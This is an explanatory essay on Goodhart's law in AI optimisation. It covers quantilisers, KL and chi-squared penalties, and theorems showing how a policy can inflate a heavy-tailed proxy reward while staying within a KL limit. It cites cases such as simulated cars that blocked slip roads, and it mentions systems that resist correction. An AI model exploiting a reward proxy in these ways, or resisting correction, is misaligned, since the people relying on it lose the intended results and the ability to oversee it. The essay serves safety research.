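Someone who has compared a hundred options must decide whether to compare a million. In the jointly normal population with a correlation of 0.8, continuing raises the winner's average goal value from 2.0 to 3.9, so stopping at a hundred gives up about half of the possible gain. If Garrabrant's circle of radius 3 limits the same population, continuing lowers the average from 1.4 to 0.5. It is therefore better to continue in the first population and stop in the second, even though ordinary options look almost the same in both.

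If the error is independent of the goal and log-concave, such as a normally distributed error, harder selection never lowers the expected goal. The optimiser can then take the highest score, while improving the proxy and correcting the forecast. If there is an extremal effect, the optimiser has to stop before the highest score. An independent heavy-tailed error also calls for stopping short, even though that failure is regressional.

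### Correcting the error without holding back

If candidates who score 80 have an average knowledge of 74, replacing 80 with 74 corrects the forecast but doesn't change the ranking. To select better candidates, the university needs a proxy that correlates more closely with knowledge. Suppose one exam has a correlation of 0.8 with knowledge, and averaging it with a second exam raises this to 0.88. The knowledge of the top-scoring candidate out of a thousand is then, on average, 2.86 standard deviations above the mean instead of 2.59. With a single exam, the university would have to examine about 3,400 candidates to do as well.

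If a second exam for everyone costs too much, the university can give it only to the candidates it has chosen. The second exam shows how good the choice was, because luck in the first exam does not carry over, but it doesn't improve the choice. Machine-learning researchers do the same when they set aside some data for testing. If the university also uses the second mark to choose, the mark is no longer an unbiased estimate, because the university is then selecting for luck in both exams.

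The errors in the two exams must also be independent. If both reuse questions from past papers, candidates who memorised those papers will do well in both, and their inflated first scores will look accurate.

### When Bayesian correction is enough

Demski and Garrabrant remark that regressional Goodhart seems the easiest form to beat, because one can use a Bayesian estimate. In one of their examples, using one leads to a better choice. The goal is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy is the goal plus or minus 10, with equal probability. An option that scores 11 is almost certainly worth 1, since the only other possible value is 21. An option that scores −8 is almost certainly worth 2, so someone using the Bayesian estimate would choose it despite its much lower score.

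However, computing the estimate is often infeasible. And if the truth is not among the hypotheses considered, a Bayesian may never fully correct their estimates, even after repeatedly seeing them turn out too high.

This is why Demski withdrew the claim that Bayes fully beats the regressional effect. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, he argues that calibration is what matters, meaning that nobody could improve the estimates by systematically raising or lowering them. A university can become calibrated without knowing the true distribution of knowledge, by recording how candidates with each mark turn out. If those who score 80 repeatedly turn out to deserve 74, the university corrects its forecast. Bayesian estimates are calibrated if the prior is right, but Demski points out that this does not hold in general.

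Calibration does not solve the extremal problem, because it comes from repeated experience and extreme values are rare. A Bayesian can give some weight to a rule that breaks down at the top, but the decision then depends on that weight. Take the university whose ten highest scorers may have memorised past papers. The usual rule predicts that they deserve about 85, while crammers would deserve 50. If the university thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that they are crammers, it expects

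0.8 · 85 + 0.2 · 50 = 78,

which is also what it expects of an ordinary candidate who scores 85. At 10 per cent it should admit the top scorers, and at 30 per cent it should pass them over. The marks of ordinary candidates say almost nothing about which figure is right. The *AISC team report* makes the same point about optimal actions in general, which tend to lie far from the region where the designers have data, so the forecast there rests heavily on the prior.

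Demski also worries about optimising an average over several possible goals. Suppose an AI system gives the true goal a weight of 0.4 and a wrong goal a weight of 0.6. A plan that scores −10 on the true goal and +8 on the wrong one has a weighted average of 0.8, so the system prefers it to doing nothing. Without further assumptions, only a weight above one half guarantees that the true goal gets any consideration.

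A commenter replied that this worst case assumes a goal roughly linear in resources. If people lose something vital, the damage may be far greater than 10. At −100, the weighted average would be −35.2, and a system that accounted for this would avoid the plan. The reply is correct, but it assumes the system has the knowledge about extreme cases that was missing before. Bayesian correction therefore covers the extremal effect to the extent that somebody has already anticipated the failure and given it about the right weight.

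### Quantilisers

A quantiliser limits selection without requiring its designers to anticipate the failure. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed it in *Quantilizers* (2016). It starts from a base distribution of options that someone considers reasonably safe, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by their likelihood. It ranks these options by proxy value and picks at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's summary of the paper describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

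Now suppose each option a has a hidden cost c(a), which is zero or more and which the proxy ignores. The quantiliser keeps only a set T of top options, with a total probability of q under γ. Each of them therefore becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and the expected cost is

Σ over T of (γ(a)/q) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ over all options of γ(a) · c(a).

The sum on the right is the expected cost of drawing from the base distribution. The inequality holds because including the remaining options cannot lower the sum. A quantiliser that uses the top 10 per cent therefore has an expected cost at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and one that uses the top 1 per cent has an expected cost at most 100 times as high.

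Suppose one plan in 10,000 causes a loss of 1,000 and the others cause none. A random plan has an expected loss of 0.1. If the harmful plans score highest, a maximiser loses 1,000 for certain. A quantiliser with q = 1 per cent picks a harmful plan one time in a hundred, so its expected loss is 10, which is exactly the bound.

MIRI adds that quantilising is optimal among strategies that keep costs low in this sense. A rule that must satisfy the bound for every possible cost cannot make any option more than 1/q times as likely, because that option might carry the whole cost. Under this limit, a rule gets the highest average proxy by giving the top-scoring options as much probability as allowed until the total reaches 1, which is what the quantiliser does. Best-of-k selection satisfies a similar bound, since it makes no option more than k times as likely, but its average proxy is slightly lower.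 If proxy scores follow a standard normal distribution, the best of 100 options averages 2.51, while a random option from the top 1 per cent averages 2.67.

The bound also shows how to choose q. Suppose the proxy is normal and has a correlation of 0.8 with the goal, apart from a hidden harm that averages 0.01 in the base distribution. The worst-case net result is 1.30 for the top 10 per cent, 1.13 for the top 1 per cent and −7.3 for the top 0.1 per cent. The best choice is about the top 3 per cent, which gives 1.48. As q shrinks, the gain grows slowly, but the possible harm grows in proportion to 1/q.

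### What holding back costs and saves

The table compares quantilisers with a maximiser that takes the best of a million options. The correlation is 0.8 in the normal population, and the circle removes every point more than 3 from the centre.

| Choice | Average goal, normal population | Average goal, inside the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Any option at random | 0 | 0 |
| Random option from the top 10% | 1.40 | 1.22 |
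| Random option from the top 1% | 2.13 | 1.41 |
| Random option from the top 0.1% | 2.69 | 1.24 |
| Best of a million | 3.89 | 0.53 |

Choosing from the top 1 per cent instead of taking the maximum loses 1.76 in the normal population and gains 0.88 inside the circle. With more options, both differences would grow, because the maximiser's average would rise without limit in the normal population and fall to zero inside the circle, while the quantiliser's would stay the same.

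A quantiliser can still optimise too hard. Inside the circle, sampling from about the top 1.5 per cent works best, and sampling from the top 0.1 per cent does worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe q as a knob that seems to improve performance as one turns it, while the risk grows until the system fails, possibly suddenly. They also ask where a trusted base distribution would come from.

MIRI also says that quantilisers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions often have very high or very low expected utility. Repetition is a problem partly because the increases in probability multiply. If a system makes ten separate decisions with q = 10 per cent, it can make a particular sequence of actions up to ten billion times as likely as before. Ranking whole plans instead would limit the increase to a factor of ten, but it would require a trusted distribution over whole plans.

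### KL penalties

Developers of language models usually limit optimisation with a penalty instead. Training maximises

average proxy − λ · (KL divergence from the starting policy),

where the weight λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. If an answer has proxy value u, the best policy under this formula multiplies its original probability by a factor proportional to e^(u/λ). High-scoring answers become more likely, and they become more so as λ shrinks.

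For a standard normal proxy, this shifts the bell curve up by 1/λ. With a correlation of 0.8, the average goal is 0.8/λ, so halving the penalty doubles the gain. Theorem 4 of *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that the average goal also grows without bound as λ approaches zero if the goal and the error are independent and light-tailed and the goal has no upper limit. Inside the circle, by contrast, a vanishing penalty leads to a proxy of 3 and a goal of 0.

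With a heavy-tailed proxy, the penalty itself stops working. Theorem 1 of the paper says that, however small a KL divergence one permits, some distribution within that limit has an average proxy as high as one likes. The proof picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of exceeding it to c/t, where c is a constant. Since these options score at least t, they add at least c to the average. The KL divergence they cause is at most about

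(c/t) · ln(1 / P(U > t)).

For a normal proxy, the logarithm grows like t², so this cost grows with t. For a heavy-tailed proxy, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks to zero.

Suppose the proxy exceeds any value x above 1 with probability x⁻³, so its average is 1.5. Let c = 10.

| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding t, before | Chance of exceeding t, after | KL divergence | Average proxy | Largest possible gain in a normal goal |
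|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 16.5 | 0.55 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 | 16.5 | 0.07 |
| 10 million | 10⁻²¹ | 1 in a million | 0.00003 | 16.5 | 0.008 |

The last column gives the goal's gain, in standard deviations. This follows from Theorem 2, by which a light-tailed quantity can gain only a limited amount from a given KL divergence, and almost nothing from a tiny one. For a normal quantity the limit is √(2 · KL). In the bottom row, the policy behaves like the original in all but one in a million cases, yet its average proxy is eleven times as high and the goal has hardly changed.

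Theorem 3 applies this to language models. A language model writes an answer one token at a time, and the reward depends only on the finished text. A policy can therefore produce any reweighting of the finished answers, including the one in the proof, through a suitable choice of probabilities for each next token. None of these three theorems assumes that the goal and the error are independent.

The theorems show that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* acknowledges that they are only one family of high-scoring policies. According to the paper, with a fixed λ the proxy and the KL divergence are more likely to both keep growing, which could still allow the goal to grow. The paper's outlook is worse when developers cap the KL divergence at a fixed value, because a policy can then raise its score by making a few exploits more extreme, and stay under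 the cap by letting the quality of ordinary answers fall back towards the starting level.

Clipping the reward prevents extreme scores. This works when huge scores are always mistakes, and researchers who train agents on Atari games routinely clip changes in score. But clipping creates a new error if the goal is itself heavy-tailed. The paper's example is an agent that trades stocks. If its profits were clipped, the size of a gain or loss beyond the limit would not affect its reward.

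### A penalty with a guarantee

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose replacing KL divergence with chi-squared divergence (χ²). χ² is the average ratio of an option's new probability to its old one, taken over the options that the new policy chooses, minus 1. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio. If the new policy makes an option a million times as likely, the ratio is a million but its logarithm is only about 14. In the middle row of the heavy-tailed example, the KL divergence is 0.0024 but χ² is about ten million, so a χ² penalty would rule that policy out.

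Their method comes with a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between proxy and goal under the starting policy, and measure both in standard deviations from their averages there. Then for any new policy that does only things the starting policy sometimes does,

gain in goal ≥ (1/r) · (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

The proof takes a few steps.

1. Let D be the proxy minus r times the goal. Under the starting policy, D averages zero and has variance 1 − r².
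2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can move the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The average of D therefore rises by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²).
3. The rise in D is the gain in the proxy minus r times the gain in the goal. Rearranging gives the bound.

The guarantee is very cautious because the only information it uses about the goal is its correlation with the proxy. For a quantiliser, χ² is 1/q − 1. The table applies the bound to a normal proxy with r = 0.8. It also gives the actual gain for the jointly normal pair and for the earlier pair, whose goal flips sign once the proxy is more than 2.5 standard deviations from its average.

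| Options kept | Guaranteed gain | Gain if jointly normal | Gain if the goal flips at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Top 30% | 0.30 | 0.93 | 1.04 |
| Top 10% | −0.06 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Top 1% | −4.1 | 2.13 | −0.84 |

Someone who insists on a guaranteed gain must stop before the top 10 per cent. This avoids a disaster if the goal flips, but gives up most of what a wide search could achieve if the population is jointly normal. A smoother rule, which gives higher-scoring options more weight, can raise the guaranteed gain to about 0.47 standard deviations, but no rule can guarantee much more in this example.

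The paper also gives a general upper limit on the guaranteed gain, (1 − √(1 − r²))/r times √χ², which is half of √χ² when r is 0.8. For every r between 0 and 1, there are cases where some policy would improve both proxy and goal, yet the guaranteed gain never rises above zero. Someone who followed the guarantee strictly would then have to keep the starting policy, which is safe but improves nothing.

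### How the penalties performed

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment for diabetes and a small garden, and on a language model. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was the average speed of all cars and the goal was to keep total commuting time short. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars learned to block the slip roads, which sped up traffic on the motorway but left the cars behind the blockage waiting indefinitely.

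In tasks with many steps, the penalty's effect also depends on what it compares. Developers usually compare the actions the two policies take in each situation. But a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time can leave a patient with very different blood sugar levels. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compared how often each policy reached each situation. They estimated the difference by training a classifier to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. For a language model that gives a single answer, the two comparisons are the same.

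| Training | Goal, insulin treatment (thousands) | Goal, language model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty on actions | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL penalty on situations and actions | −48.9 | – |
| χ² penalty on situations and actions | −47.6 | – |

Each of these penalties prevented the collapse. For insulin treatment, what the penalty compared mattered far more than whether it used KL or χ². For the language model, χ² did better than KL, but by less than the KL results varied between training runs. In the traffic simulation, a χ² penalty on situations alone did worse than one on actions.

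The figures also somewhat overstate how well every method works, because the researchers report results at the penalty strength that did best on the true goal. A developer who cannot measure the goal could not choose the strength this way. The theory does suggest a strength for the χ² penalty, based on the correlation and the spread of the proxy under the starting policy, and a developer can estimate the correlation from a sample of ordinary cases.

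Stopping training early is simpler, but it requires similar knowledge. If developers can measure the goal during training, they can stop when it begins to fall. Otherwise they have to assume something about how far the proxy can diverge from the goal. Karwowski et al.'s stopping rule, for example, needs an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Setting that limit higher than necessary makes training stop sooner and loses part of the possible gain.

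### Are these mistakes avoidable?

Manheim considers both failures avoidable mistakes, provided that nobody allows unconstrained optimisation with a fixed metric. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* concludes that either the system's power to optimise must be limited or people must be able to correct the metric as they go. Manheim thinks similar methods should work against both failures, and that researchers already know roughly what to look for.

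Maier and colleagues are less confident. They argue that nobody can write down everything the developers of a general-purpose AI system want, so nobody can measure the tail of the error either. They therefore consider harmful over-optimisation a plausible default if training continues without limit. Since the point where harm begins is unknown in advance, they call for a principled limit on optimisation. Developers could stop training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restrict the model's capacity so that it cannot optimise further.

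Both positions reject unlimited optimisation of a fixed proxy, but they differ over whether people can tell when to stop. Manheim relies on external checks during optimisation. Maier and colleagues worry about systems that may resist correction after a first mistake. For those systems, a check that detects the point where the proxy fails only after passing it comes too late.

But if nobody can locate the breaking point, nobody knows how large a safety margin their proposal needs. Their default also looks too pessimistic for choosing among a few dozen answers with current reward models, where declines have been rare. Quantilisers and χ² penalties partly solve the margin problem, because they set the limit without locating the breaking point. They instead need a trusted starting distribution and an estimate of the average cost, or the correlation, within it. Developers can measure these on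 ordinary cases, so they seem a better basis for a limit than a guess about where the proxy will fail.

### Telling which failure is near

The most direct test is to select options more and more strongly on the proxy, measure the goal at each level of selection, and compare the results with the predictions of the rule derived from ordinary options. Any drop below the prediction is the extremal part of the shortfall. This gap can grow quickly, as in the circle example.

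| Options selected | Average proxy | Predicted goal | Actual goal | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.60 | 1.28 | 1.22 | 0.07 |
| Top 1% | 2.22 | 1.78 | 1.41 | 0.36 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.53 | 2.02 | 1.24 | 0.78 |

The goal varies around the prediction with a standard deviation of up to 0.6, so detecting the gap would take a few hundred accurate measurements in the top 10 per cent but only about a dozen in the top 1 per cent. A practitioner who can make only a few measurements should make them at the strongest selection that is still safe to try. The measurements must not share the proxy's errors, so a second reward model trained on the same data would be a poor choice, and careful human judgement would be better.

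The correlation among the selected options is no substitute for this test, since it falls in the harmless normal case too.

The same measurements give a sample of errors, and a plot can show whether their tail is heavy. The plot sets the largest errors, in sorted order, against the values that an exponential distribution would produce. A roughly straight line suggests an exponential tail. A curve that bends upwards suggests a heavier one, which would make a wide search dangerous even without a change of regime. Separate plots for good and bad options are useful because errors that are large mainly among bad options can do harm even if their tails are light.

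A developer can estimate the risk of rare disasters by checking a sample of ordinary options. If none of 10,000 is harmful, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the harmful share is below 3 in 10,000. If that is right, the quantiliser bound limits the chance of harm to 3 per cent for a random choice from the top 1 per cent of options. The limit rises to 30 per cent for the top 0.1 per cent, so finding no harm in the sample is little reassurance there.

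When nobody can measure the goal, a developer can still measure how far the selected options have moved from ordinary ones, and can use the classifier from Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty as a warning. If the classifier can hardly distinguish the two groups, the rule learned from ordinary options probably still applies on the whole, though a rare exploit could escape detection. If it distinguishes them easily, selection may have left the typical region or may simply have found better options of the usual kind, and somebody needs to inspect a few of them to find out which.
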